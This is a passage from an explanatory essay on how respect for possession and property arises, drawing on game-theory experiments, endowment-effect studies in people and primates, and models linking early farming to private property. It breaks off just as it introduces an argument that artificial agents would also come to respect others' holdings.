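In theory, red and blue should have settled contests as well as possession. When Oprea and colleagues divided students into two groups, one group became more hawkish and the other more dovish, even though the students saw no roles. But each of those students only had to do the opposite of what most opponents were doing, and could keep adjusting for two minutes. The players in Rome had to learn one response for red and another for blue in only 30 rounds.

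Earlier results suggest that the amount of practice matters. Oprea and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Friedman in which players in two separate groups repeated a Hawk–Dove game 10 to 16 times. Only 14% of cases came within one player of a complete split, and 81% stayed close to the mixed equilibrium.

Even with continuous play, separation was slow and contentious. The overall share of Hawks should have fallen from two-thirds to one-half as the groups separated, but it fell only about half that far within a period. By the end, students earned about 77% of the highest possible total, compared with 55% when everyone played everyone, but the gain came at the dovish group's expense.

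Which group became hawkish depended partly on chance. At the start of each period, the software gave every student a random action. If these actions clearly favoured the group that had been more hawkish in the previous period, that group stayed more hawkish about 90% of the time. If they clearly favoured the other group, the roles reversed about half the time.

Students also seemed to resist giving way. In later periods with two groups, Hawk play jumped at the start and began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups engaged in short vendettas, which self-interest gradually ended. A cue that everyone already interprets the same way could avoid this stage, which is a practical advantage of possession over an arbitrary label.

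### When a convention is worth having

People may ignore possession when there is little to fight over. DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, tested this in a virtual world where ten participants controlled avatars that could gather food or fight over it. Participants could exchange the food for cash. Food was spread evenly in one condition and lay in patches in the other. The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win in the patchy world, but not in the even world, where costly fights were rare.

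The Hawk–Dove game helps to explain why. In a population that ignores roles, fights waste a fraction V/C of the available value, which was 40% in the earlier example. If equally good food lies a few steps away, winning a particular piece is worth much less. With V = 0.2 and C still 10, fights waste only 2%. A convention would still be stable, but people would gain little from learning it.

DeScioli and Wilson interpret their result as an ownership convention that people apply in response to costly fighting. The result is good evidence that respect for the first arrival depends on circumstances, since a habit of always deferring to whoever came first should have appeared in both worlds. The experiment also resembles the prior-residence effect in animals more closely than the Rome experiment does, because participants became owners by arriving first rather than by being assigned the role.

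### Rules for catching whales

In these experiments it was clear who held the resource. Whalers faced the harder problem of deciding what counted as holding a whale. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that they developed different rules for different prey, without help from any state. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. Under their rule, "fast-fish, loose-fish", a whale belonged to a boat only while attached to it by a line. American crews hunted sperm whales, which could drag a boat under. They came to use "iron holds the whale", which let the first boat to harpoon a whale keep its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit, even with no line attached. Because the claim could outlast physical control, the American rule was closer to property than the British rule, which protected possession.

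In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012), Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues tried to reproduce this process with 144 students in 24 groups. Each student controlled a stick figure that chased white circles and threw lines at them. A whole circle was worth $1 in the first two treatments. If two students pulled in the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost. If three did, each got 11 cents. Students began in pairs, joined their group of six halfway through, and could chat between hunts. For an extra 10 cents, they could buy a line that coloured the circle, marking it as theirs if it escaped.

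This was a harder problem than a Hawk–Dove game, in which an intruder loses by attacking a determined owner. Here, striking a circle already on another student's line was profitable even when the first student had done nothing wrong and was sure to keep pulling. For the slower prey, the first line succeeded 75% of the time and a second striker's line 90% of the time. A second striker could expect about 39 cents from a line costing 10, while the first striker's expected return fell from 75 cents to about 24. Restraint therefore had to come from agreement, fear of retaliation or concern for the others.

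Three of the six groups hunting slow prey achieved it. Near the end, they averaged 1.8 wasteful strikes per period, while the other three averaged 8.0 and remained in a free-for-all. The six groups hunting faster, harder-to-catch prey averaged 4.3 wasteful strikes, after an adjustment for the extra lines that such prey required, and none did as well as the best three.

In each successful group, someone proposed a rule in the chat. One student suggested "first tagged first served", and the others agreed. Another group decided to steal only from a player called Green, who had been taking everyone else's catch. Green later stopped taking it.

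Wilson and colleagues then tested whether some groups had failed because of who was in them. They recruited 12 students for each of six further sessions. After the pair stage, they put the three pairs with the fewest wasteful strikes into one group and the three with the most into another, without telling the students. Over the last six periods with slow prey, the restrained groups averaged a total of 9.3 wasteful strikes, compared with 29.3 for the others. Five of the six restrained groups mostly followed the possession rule, and the sixth mostly marked its prey and followed the rule of the first harpoon.

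Ellickson's theory predicts that a rule will change when it no longer suits the prey. When the researchers switched to faster prey, order weakened in the restrained groups, and three of the six showed a statistically clear break. But the groups did not move decisively to the other rule in the 13 remaining periods. The experiment therefore supports the claim that conditions affect whether a rule works, but offers little evidence that people soon find the best replacement.

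Players who agreed not to steal could still disagree about what counted as stealing. In one restrained group, Green marked a circle, it escaped, and Teal caught it. Green demanded half, but Teal replied that Green had lost it, and paid nothing. Each player was applying one of the two historical rules.

### Taking from someone who cannot fight back

An intruder that retreats in a Hawk–Dove game may only want to avoid a fight. In *Thou shalt not steal*, Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup tested how much people respect possession without that threat by letting them take property from strangers who could do nothing about it. They divided 226 participants in Rome into pairs and gave each person five lottery scratchcards worth €1 each. One member of each pair could take any number of the other's cards, give away some of their own, or do neither.

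The researchers made sure that nobody, including themselves, could link a decision to a person. Participants invented their own codes and made their choices inside a privacy box, replacing any card they moved with a piece of cardboard of the same size so that an envelope would not feel lighter after a theft. Participants brought the cards from home in some sessions and earned them by placing 200 sliders in others.

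Only 17 of the 113 deciders (15%) made no net gain. The average decider gained 2.7 cards, just over half of what the other person had. Deciders showed somewhat more respect for possession when the owners had earned their cards, especially on a looser measure that still counted a gain of one card as respect. Respect was highest in the version that combined earned cards with a €5 participation fee, but even there only 23% of deciders gained no cards.

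These results fit the convention view fairly well, since on that view much of the deference should disappear when the owner cannot fight. Fabbri and colleagues also cite Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, who found earlier that most players in Hawk–Dove games showed no concern for their opponent's payoff.

Deciders still showed some restraint, because a purely selfish one would have taken all five cards. Faillo and colleagues regard this as evidence of a weak internal respect for property, but it might equally reflect a wish to leave a stranger with something. The two motives are hard to separate when taking a card also makes someone else poorer.

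The experiment may also have made taking seem more acceptable than it would be elsewhere, since the instructions listed it as an option. Owners expected to lose between 2.4 and 3.4 cards on average, close to what they did lose. Deciders who thought the owner expected a larger loss tended to take more. People may therefore have treated the experiment as a game in which taking was allowed, and might still condemn someone who took a scratchcard from a stranger's bag.

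Other studies have found stronger reluctance to take. In one that Faillo and colleagues describe, 85% of deciders preferred a game in which they could only give to one in which they could only take, and were willing to pay an average of 30% of their money for it. Faillo and colleagues object that in earlier studies the other person did not yet own the money when the decider chose, or the decider was not fully anonymous. Their design avoids both problems, so it better tests what people do when nobody can identify or punish them, but most people handle other people's belongings under very different conditions.

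### What participants bring with them

The Rome experiment removed legal enforcement, but not what students had learned from living under property law. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that possession may carry cultural meaning that a colour does not, and their results suggest that this matters a great deal. Groups that had only a random colour to go by mostly failed to coordinate, and there is no custom about whether red should yield to blue. Colours worked well when they were earned by winning a contest, which does have a familiar meaning.

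The whaling experiment has the same limitation. "First tagged first served" is the familiar queueing rule "first come, first served" with one word changed, and Sugden argued that people can extend a convention to a new situation by analogy. Hardly any of the students could have known that they were re-enacting a whale hunt, so they were not copying the whalers, and they had to work out how the queueing rule applied to moving circles. But they did not have to invent the idea that being first creates a claim.

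The economist Bart Wilson, who worked on both the foraging and whaling experiments, came to see this as central to how property arises. His 2015 paper *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* argues that people build rules of property from more than costs and benefits. They begin with a largely unspoken sense of how to treat other people's things, and state a rule only when someone violates that sense. The dispute between Green and Teal fits this description. Both based their claims on what had happened to the circle, and neither simply said that they wanted the money.

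On Wilson's account, the experiments are better evidence about how people apply and adapt a convention than about how the first one began. His account also weakens the comparison with evolutionary models, which usually start with strategies that carry no moral meaning. The students shared an expectation about owners before the first round, which is probably why no group had to learn by trial and error whether owners or intruders should win.

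Researchers still disagree about where that expectation comes from. Fabbri and colleagues point to experiments in which young children defend what they hold and recognise what belongs to others, and suggest that the disposition is partly innate. *Primacy of property or the subordination of property rights* takes the opposite view, that property is a custom each generation has to learn, much as it learns to make tools or tell stories. Experiments with adults cannot decide between these views. Evidence from children is also hard to interpret, because by the time children are old enough to take part, adults have usually spent years teaching them which things they may not take.

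## The endowment effect as an evolved attachment to possessions

If holding a thing makes a person want it more, children might not need to be taught to defend what they hold. Economists call this attachment the endowment effect and usually measure it through trade.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. The mugs sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. Because the mugs were given out regardless of who liked them most, about half, or 11, should have changed hands in each market. Only about a fifth of those trades took place. The median owner wanted more than twice what the median buyer would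 pay. Big Think puts the median buyer's price at between $2.25 and $2.75.

The same students had just traded tokens that each could redeem for a fixed sum of cash. Over three markets they made 33 trades, exactly as many as theory predicted, so confusion or a habit of haggling is unlikely to explain the mug results. Trading also did not increase when the researchers repeated the mug market. They attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

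### Attachment as a reason to fight

In *The evolution of private property*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2007) used this attachment to explain how possession could be secure without law, building on the Hawk–Dove game and contests of persistence. Econlib quotes one of his examples, a pair of sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. The nest would have been just as useful to another pair, so it is puzzling that none tried to steal it. Suppose a nest is worth 10 and costs 4 to build. If thieves and builders are equally strong and fight equally hard, each side wins half the time. Ignoring the cost of fighting, builders average 5 − 4 = 1 and thieves average 5, so thieves do better than builders.

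Now suppose that birds mind losing a nest more than they mind not having one. A pair might accept losses of up to 20 to keep its nest but only up to 10 to take another pair's. To win a nest worth 10, a challenger would have to outlast opponents willing to lose 20, so it does better to leave. The builders then keep their nest without a fight and earn 10 − 4 = 6.

Attachment works here as a commitment. Owners who cared only about the nest's real value would give up once they had lost 10 in the fight, and challengers could count on that. An attached owner would keep fighting, so its threat to defend the nest is credible even without the reputation that owners needed in Berger and De Silva's model of theft.

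Attachment can also turn an arbitrary cue into a real difference in motivation. The nest adds equally to either pair's offspring, and neither pair is stronger, so the asymmetry is uncorrelated in terms of reproductive success. Yet whichever pair holds the nest will fight harder for it. This complicates the evidence from animals, because a change in motivation like that of the crickets in shelters may just be how an animal follows a convention.

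The argument does not explain why animals should become attached to their own things. If they cared little for what they held and coveted what others held, intruders would fight harder and owners would give way. Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, report Gintis's answer that populations in which owners win have higher average payoffs and should come to dominate when resources are scarce. This answer relies on selection between groups, which Maynard Smith and Price had rejected as an explanation of restrained fighting. Eswaran and Neary also object that owners and intruders choose equal effort in Gintis's formal model, whereas his argument needs owners to fight harder.

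Krier points out that deference to possessors makes possession more valuable, so attachment could also be a result of the convention.

Gintis's evidence from animals is mixed. He considered Davies's butterfly experiments especially clear, but later work undermined them. He also cites Sigg and Falett's test of hamadryas baboons, in which a low-ranking animal had a can of food for five minutes before a dominant one entered the cage. No male took the can from another male within half an hour, but dominant males took it from females in two-thirds of trials, and dominant females took it from other females in half. The baboons therefore respected some owners much more than others.

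His evidence from children suggests that attachment to possessions develops before respect for other people's. In a 1982 study of a day-care centre, Bakeman and Brownlee recorded children's attempts to take objects from each other, about 12 an hour in a group of one-year-olds and 5 an hour in a group of three-year-olds. In both groups, takers succeeded more often if they had played with the object within the last minute. Among the three-year-olds, holders also resisted less when the taker had just played with the object. Among the one-year-olds, resistance depended mainly on which child was dominant. Bakeman and Brownlee concluded that toddlers use possession to make their own claims but do not yet accept the same claims from others.

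### Attachment as a bargaining advantage

Attachment can be useful even if nobody fights. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003), in *Learning to Like What You Have*, show how it could evolve through barter. In their model, one group owns one kind of food, another group owns a different kind, and a mixed diet is healthier. If F(x, y) is the fitness that a person gets from amounts x and y of the two foods, someone who starts with the first food acts as if the payoff were

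F(x, y) + ex

where e measures attachment. Two people meet and agree on the exchange that maximises the product of their gains, as they perceive them, over keeping what they have.

Attachment can help an owner who sells for money. Suppose a tool is worth 4 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and they split the gain equally. The price is 7, and the owner gains 3. An owner who feels the tool is worth 6 will hold out for 8 and gain 4. But an owner who feels it is worth 11 will not sell to this buyer.

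In the barter model, attachment improves a person's bargaining position but also leaves them with too much of their own food. Huck and colleagues prove that a small attachment always brings more benefit than harm, so a population without any attachment is unstable. They do not establish how strong the attachment will become. When everyone has it, people trade less than would be best for them. Carmichael and MacLeod (1998), in *Fair Territory*, also find that successful bargainers develop an endowment effect.

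This explanation assumes respect for possession, since nobody in Huck and colleagues' model can seize the other person's food. It fits Krier's suggestion that the convention could have come first.

### Attachment to what one has made

In Eswaran and Neary's model, some individuals get the chance to produce food, for example by hunting a hare, and others try to take a share of it by force. If the producer puts effort e₁ into the contest and the intruder puts in e₂, the producer keeps a fraction e₁/(e₁ + e₂) of the food. Everyone inherits two valuations, v₁ for food they produced and v₂ for food someone else produced. A valuation of 1 means a person values food at exactly what it contributes to fitness.

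Selection pushes both valuations below 1, because someone who cares less wastes less effort in contests and provokes less effort from the opponent. But a producer who cares too little about the food also hunts too little. Selection therefore lowers v₁ less than v₂, so people value their own product more than someone else's.

Producers need not value food much more highly than intruders do. If every producer faces a challenge and output rises with the square root of hunting effort, the model gives v₁ ≈ 0.87 and v₂ ≈ 0.65. The producer puts 0.40 into the contest and the intruder 0.35, and the producer keeps 54% of the food. In this model v₁ is always below 1 and v₂ always above one-half, so producers never value food twice as highly as intruders do. Mug owners asked for more than twice what buyers offered, so the model would not by itself explain so large an effect.

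If the holder did not produce what it holds, the two sides value it equally unless the holder has an advantage in the contest. If the holder's effort counts for twice as much as the intruder's, the holder's valuation is about 0.72 and the intruder's about 0.62, and the holder keeps 60%. Eswaran and Neary conclude that the holder also tries harder, but their equations give efforts of about 0.28 for the holder and 0.38 for the intruder, so the holder keeps more only because its effort is more effective.

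In this model, people fight harder for what they have made but not for what they merely hold. That agrees with the experiment in Rome, where owners more often defended tokens they had earned than tokens they had been given. Eswaran and Neary cite similar results from experiments in which one person divides money with a stranger. People gave away about 20% of money they had not earned but almost none of what they had earned, and they gave more when the stranger had earned it. Adults may have learned such ideas about what people deserve, so these results are weak evidence of an instinct.

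Eswaran and Neary's model has no anti-Bourgeois equilibrium, partly because owners start with an advantage or have produced the food themselves. Tsuneki (2017), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of the Assignment of Property Rights*, lets trespassers also add to the value of the disputed item. The attachment that evolves then depends on how productive owners and trespassers are and on how common owners are.

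Both this model and the barter model require people to perceive how attached their opponent is. Otherwise, attachment would neither raise a price nor discourage an intruder. Eswaran and Neary argue that faces and posture reveal feelings, and cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of people could deliberately produce expressions of anger or fear. Their argument makes the assumption plausible for people who meet face to face.

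### Apes, monkeys and foragers

Eswaran and Neary believe that this sense of ownership is universal because all humans share an evolutionary past. If it is also much older than humans, other primates should have it. Researchers usually test this by giving an animal one item and offering to exchange it for another.

Whether apes show an endowment effect depends on the item. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) summarises the main studies. In 2007, Sarah Brosnan and colleagues found the effect in chimpanzees for food but the opposite for toys. Kanngiesser and colleagues found it in great apes for food but not for tools, except in orangutans, which showed it for neither. Brosnan's group later found that chimpanzees held on to tools only when they could use them immediately to get food. Vanderbilt University (2012) describes work by Brosnan and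 the legal scholar Owen Jones that used evolutionary theory to predict when the effect would appear. An attachment limited to immediately useful things could help an animal defend food, but it is much narrower than a general attachment to possessions.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported the endowment effect in capuchin monkeys in 2008. Capuchins and humans are distant relatives, so the trait could be very old. But experimenters first have to train monkeys to trade, and the training might produce the effect.

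Apicella and colleagues tested the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who live by hunting and gathering and have little experience of trade. They gave each of 91 adults a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for a different one, then did the same with lighters. Because chance determined which item people started with, they should have swapped half the time if ownership made no difference. People in remote camps swapped 53% of the time, but those living near a village that tourists often visited swapped only 25% of the time.

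The difference is unlikely to have arisen because people who were more attached to their possessions moved closer to the village. In a comparison of camps on opposite sides of the lake, only 3.8% of social ties crossed it, which suggests that few people had moved. The tourists had brought paid work, new goods and unfamiliar customs as well as trade, so Apicella and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The study also covered only eight camps.

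### Objections and replies

The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that experimental procedures produce much of the effect. People may assume that an experimenter gave them the better item, or keep what is already in their hands because it is easier. Apicella and colleagues therefore used a stricter procedure with some participants, in which they put both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one the person owned, and handed over nothing until the person had chosen. The difference between the two groups of Hadza was about 32 percentage points with the ordinary procedure and 21 with the stricter one. Procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the evidence for the 21-point difference is weaker.

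Another difficulty for the evolutionary explanation is that John List (2003) found no endowment effect among experienced traders of sports cards. But Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had already excluded goods bought for resale from the effect, since a dealer expects to part with them. List's traders may also have learned to overcome an attachment that most people have.

The remote Hadza cannot have unlearned the effect through trading, so they are stronger evidence against a universal instinct. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the attachment may be ancient but that Hadza customs suppress it. Someone with two knives, for example, will soon face demands to give one away. The effect may instead be a reluctance to accept a bad price, which people can feel only once they know roughly what things normally cost.

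Huck and colleagues' explanation fits the Hadza result better than Eswaran and Neary's does, because it allows attachment to spread by imitation as well as by genes. People near the village had begun selling bows and arrows to tourists, and tourist traffic there had grown from about one car a week in the 1995 high season to 10 to 20 a week in 2010, when the study took place. People could have learned to copy successful bargainers in those fifteen years, which is far too short a time for genetic change.

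The result is less damaging to Gintis's argument. Swapping one lighter for another is voluntary and leaves a person with a lighter, so willingness to swap is weak evidence of how someone would respond to a thief. A direct test of his argument would measure how hard people resist having their possessions taken.

### Ownership without attachment

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, argues that intuitions about ownership come from two mental systems working together. One handles competition for resources and exists in many species. The other handles cooperation that benefits everyone involved, such as sharing, collective action and trade. The systems respond to cues in a situation and produce judgements such as "this is hers". This explanation does not start from how much people value what they hold.

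Boyer applies the model to seats on a bus and places in a queue. A standing passenger may want a seat more than the person sitting in it and still feel that it is taken. The competition system could register who got there first, and the cooperation system could register that everyone benefits if passengers leave occupied seats alone. Attachment alone explains this case less well, because the person who gives way may want the seat more.

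The model also allows for disagreement about ownership. Boyer uses it to discuss squatters and indigenous land rights, where both sides may be strongly attached to the same land and an observer cannot tell from attachment alone whose it is. Boyer rejects the view that intuitions about ownership simply come from social norms, because that view does not explain why people have those norms.

Children respect ownership but great apes do not, according to the title of a 2019 study by Kanngiesser and colleagues that Boyer cites. Yet most great apes show an endowment effect for food. Apes can evidently be attached to what they hold without respecting what others hold, much like the toddlers in the day-care centre.

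## Farming, storage and private property in prehistory

Even if respect for ownership is an old human trait, people seem to have applied it to few things before about 12,000 years ago, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Judging by more recent foragers, any member of a group could use its territory, and a hunter who killed a large animal had to share the meat. Private claims to fields, herds and stores of food became widespread only with farming.

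Foragers respect possession in some matters. Freeman and Anderies (2014), in *A Comparative Ethnoarchaeological Analysis of Corporate Territorial Ownership*, describe foragers' most basic rule as "you harvest it, you own it". Among the Western Shoshoni of North America, for example, wild food belonged to the person or family that worked to collect it. A duty to share can override this rule, however. Hadza foragers own the berries they pick away from camp, but share them more often once they have carried them home.

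Sharing suits people who move often. *The economics of early inequality* notes that mobile foragers can store little food and that sharing protects them against bad luck and injury. A hunter who has more meat than one family can eat before it spoils loses little by sharing it, and can expect a share when the next hunt fails.

### When ground is worth defending

In 1978, the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith proposed that people claim land for their exclusive use when the benefits outweigh the effort of guarding it, an idea known as economic defensibility. A family can live off a small area that is easy to patrol if food is dense and predictable, but needs far more land than it can watch if food is scattered or moves about. Guarding land is also worthwhile only if there are enough competitors for it.

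Farming greatly reduces the area needed to feed a family. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply over two-thirds of the calories for a family of five. Recent foragers used about 60 square kilometres for the same number of people. If both areas were square, the farmers would have 400 metres of boundary to watch and the foragers about 31 kilometres.

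The Clear Lake Pomo of California applied different rules to different foods on the same land. The village of Elem divided its mainland territory into nearly ninety tracts, and each family owned the oak trees on its own tract. Outside the acorn season, other villagers could cross these tracts to hunt and had the right to any game they killed. Oak trees stay in one place and bear acorns in a known season, while deer move between tracts. This pattern agrees with the results from DeScioli and Wilson's virtual world, where the first to arrive had an advantage only if food lay in patches.

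Other cases are harder to interpret. Owens Valley Paiute bands owned seed grounds, which they irrigated to make the seeds dense and predictable, but Freeman and Anderies point out that ownership may have come first and given people a reason to irrigate. In the Kalahari, Elizabeth Cashdan found that groups controlled access more tightly where rainfall was less reliable, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Defenders of the theory reply that if neighbours have their bad years at different times, both gain by recognising each other's territories and granting permission to visit. That is plausible, but the theory is difficult to refute if it can explain strict control in both reliable and unreliable places.

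In their lecture slides *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2018) ask whether a new software app is more like a cow, which suits private ownership, or a kudu, a wild antelope.

### Why farming and property need each other

About fifty years ago, two men from the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. Other Batek harvested it and felt obliged to share it with the whole group, as they did with any large amount of food. The two men gave up farming.

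Bowles and Choi think this problem held farming back for thousands of years. A farmer has to invest seed and labour months before the harvest, which makes little sense if others can claim the crop. Early farming also did little to make up for this risk. Bowles compared 15 crops grown by simple methods with the food that five foraging populations collected, and found that the crops yielded only 63% as many calories per hour of work. The data come from recent times, so they are indirect evidence about the first farmers.

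In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi simulated a population of small groups. Each agent either farmed or foraged, and had one of three ways of dividing food. Sharers always shared. Civics shared and helped punish anyone who refused. Bourgeois agents kept what they produced and left other people's crops alone. Agents sometimes changed their behaviour or moved to another group, groups sometimes fought, and farm yields varied with a climate record from Greenland ice. In the simulation, farming and property spread together, at about the time they appear in the archaeological record. According to NPR's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), farming evolved only in groups that recognised private property.

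The 2019 model is simpler, leaves out the unconditional sharers, and can be solved with algebra. Each person produces something worth V, meets a partner, and plays a Hawk–Dove game over each of the two products. A Civic splits both products equally unless the partner is known for refusing to share, in which case the Civic fights for both. A Bourgeois fights for their own product and leaves the partner's alone, except that with probability m they contest it because possession is unclear or they pretend it is.

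With V = 4, C = 10 and m = 0, a lone Bourgeois among Civics averages −3 while the Civics average 4. Among Bourgeois, a lone Civic averages 1 and the others 4. Both ways of life are therefore stable, and Bourgeois does better only if its share of the group exceeds

[V(1 − m) + C(1 + m)]/(2C)

In the example, this threshold is 70% when possession is always clear and 85% when Bourgeois players contest half of all claims. A single person who starts to claim private property therefore gets into fights and gains nothing.

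Farming lowers the threshold because a field or a penned animal has a more obvious owner than wild food does. Suppose a forager collects 4 and a farmer harvests 4 but must set aside 1 as seed. If everyone shares, a forager keeps 2 from their own product and a farmer only 1. If everyone is Bourgeois, and people contest wild food half the time but crops only 10% of the time, a forager averages 0.5 from their own product and a farmer 2.3. A farmer does better than a forager once more than 36% of the group is Bourgeois, even though farming produces less after seed is set aside.

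Bowles and Choi identify four paths a group may take if enough of its members happen to start claiming property at once. The percentages below continue the example, and the cases are those Bowles and Choi propose.

| Path | Claims to wild food contested | Initial share of Bourgeois | Result | Proposed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False start** | 50% | 50% | Farming pays at first, but property collapses and farming with it | Ohalo II in Israel, 23,000 years ago |
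| **Property and farming together** | 50% | 80% | Farming begins and makes property stable | Çatalhöyük in Turkey, 9,000 years ago |
| **Property first** | 25% | 80% | Everyone adopts property, and then farming pays | Abu Hureyra in Syria; Huaca Prieta in Peru |
| **Property only** | 20% | 80% | Everyone adopts property, but farming never pays | Parts of California before European contact |

Bowles and Choi have changed their minds about the order in which farming and private property usually arose. In 2002 they thought that farming came first, in 2013 that the two evolved together, and by 2019 that property probably came first, among settled foragers.

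Clear possession of wild food makes it easier for foragers to adopt property but leaves them with less to gain from crops. This creates a tension in the latest view, because the settled foragers with the most secure property would have had the least reason to farm. With the numbers in this example, farming can be worthwhile only if Bourgeois foragers contest more than about 24% of claims to wild food.

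The model also leaves farmers worse off than the sharers they replaced. In the example, Civic foragers have an average payoff of 4, whereas Bourgeois farmers average 2 after losses from seed and occasional fights. Farming reduces conflict among people who already claim private property, but Civics who share with each other do not fight at all. In the model, only chance can move a group away from sharing.

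The transition is much less likely to start by chance in a large group. Suppose each member of a sharing group has a 20% chance of trying the Bourgeois strategy in any period. If people contest half of all claims, all five members of a group of five must try it at once, which happens in one period in 3,125. If settling down reduces contested claims to 10%, four members are enough, and the chance rises to about 1 in 150. At the same 10% rate, the chance in a group of 20 is only about 1 in 5.5 million. Bowles and Choi accept that chance could not have changed the rules in villages of perhaps a hundred families, and suggest that the villagers may have discussed and agreed on new ones. This is realistic, but it replaces the model's explanation of how the transition starts.

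### Testing the model against other assumptions and dates

Nobody knows how often people in the early Holocene changed groups or how much they lost by fighting. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas therefore rebuilt the 2013 simulation in 2015 and varied 11 such quantities at once. As they explain in *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups* (The Conversation), they tried 12 million random combinations and looked for those in which most people were farming by 9,000 years ago. Farming did best in groups of about four to six people with secure property in crops, and it could spread even if it produced less food than foraging.

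Farming also required people to experiment occasionally but not often. Packham (2015), in *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture*, reports that when agents experimented often, the share of farmers settled near 50% because agents kept switching back and forth. The security of crops affected the outcome, but how often people contested wild food made little difference. This supports the claim that farming needed property. It gives less support to the 2019 argument that clearer possession among foragers helped farming emerge, although the two models differ. The study shows only which conditions produce farmers in the simulation, and its groups of four to six are much smaller than the early villages of southwest Asia.

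The dates fit this explanation loosely. The climate became warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago. Bowles and Choi date the first domesticated crops to 11,500 years ago in southwest Asia, 10,000 in northern Peru, 9,000 in Mexico and 5,000 in the eastern United States. States appeared thousands of years later, so they cannot have imposed property on the first farmers. But the crops appeared anywhere from 200 to 6,700 years after the climate changed, which is compatible with many explanations. The dates are also uncertain. *Unravelling domestication*, a 2025 overview, reports that rice began adapting to cultivation in central China around 6,000 years ago, while Bowles and Choi date Chinese rice and millet to 8,000 years ago. The overview also argues that no single cause can explain why farming arose in such different places.

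Farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times at most, and this rarity is better evidence for the model. Foragers knew how plants grew, and many lived on good farmland, so many more groups should have taken up farming if it had simply become more productive as the climate improved. Data on 870 small societies, mostly from the mid-twentieth century, also suggest two stable ways of life. About 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming, and another 23% got at least 85% from it. But 21% got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming, so mixed economies were not rare.

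A rival explanation also does not depend on farming having higher yields. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* proposes that growing populations formed larger groups, whose members quarrelled more about how to divide food. In this account, farming eased the quarrels by letting people control what they produced while still cooperating. Bowles and Choi cite burials that suggest the population of the Levant was stable or falling for almost 800 years before farming began. If those estimates are right, population growth cannot have started the process there.

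### What storage can show about ownership

A claim to own something leaves no physical trace, so archaeologists look at where people kept their food. Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson reported in 2009 that people at Dhra' in Jordan built granaries about 11,300 years ago, before they had domesticated cereals. The granaries stood between the houses and had raised floors that let air circulate and kept rodents out. People there evidently stored large amounts of wild grain, so storage did not require domesticated crops.

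In later villages, people moved their stores indoors. At Çatalhöyük, households kept farmed food in places that outsiders could not easily reach, but displayed their hunting successes openly. This fits the idea that people treated crops as private while still sharing game. Yet Bowles and Choi also report a change from public to private storage at Dobranichevka, a camp of mammoth hunters, at least 7,000 years before farming, which suggests that foragers could make this change without crops.

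A store's location is evidence of possession because it shows who could easily take the food. It is weaker evidence of property, which depends on whose claims others recognised. A granary between houses may have held a common stock or separate family shares, and a family may have owed relatives part of the grain in its back room. The archaeologist Robert Bettinger argues that Native Californians could not have begun to store food until they agreed that it was private or family property. Some early communities kept communal stores, however, so his argument does not apply everywhere, and a store alone does not establish that the food was private property.

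*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (2025) finds no marked differences in house size during the first 2,000 years of the Neolithic. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) date lasting differences in wealth to at least 4,000 years after farming began, and suggest that strongly egalitarian customs had delayed them. Early farmers may therefore have owned their harvests and still faced heavy pressure to share them. Houses of similar size would also be consistent with much weaker property rights than Bowles and Choi assume.

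### Farmers who hold land in common

Many farmers have never had private land. *Fallow Lengths and the Structure of Property Rights* (Le Rossignol, Lowes and Montero, 2024; revised April 2026) reports that communal rights to land have been more common across societies than private ones. It attributes much of the variation to fallow, the period when farmers leave land idle to recover its fertility. If land needs to lie fallow for three-quarters of the time, a family that cultivates two hectares must also protect six idle ones. A community can guard idle land with less effort than families can separately.

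One study estimated the necessary fallow from soil, climate and crops, so that the measure would not depend on farmers' choices. Across 98 sampled societies, a fallow requirement one standard deviation higher was associated with land rights that were 0.27 standard deviations more communal. The relationship is modest, but it extends the idea of economic defensibility to farmers, who may also find that some land takes too much effort to guard alone.

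Common land is a serious objection to the idea that farming led directly to private land, but a weaker one to Bowles and Choi's model, which requires only that people keep what they grow. Among the Ashanti of Ghana, land belonged to the ancestors and nobody could sell it, but individuals could sell their crops. An outsider who stopped using a plot lost it to the community, so their claim ended soon after their possession did. Among the Azande of South Sudan, a cultivator could leave a plot for years and still claim damages of up to five spears from anyone who settled there.

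## The argument that any capable agents would respect holdings

All the animals and people discussed so far share some evolutionary history. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that respect for what others hold should arise much more widely, even among artificial agents and alien civilisations that share none of that history.

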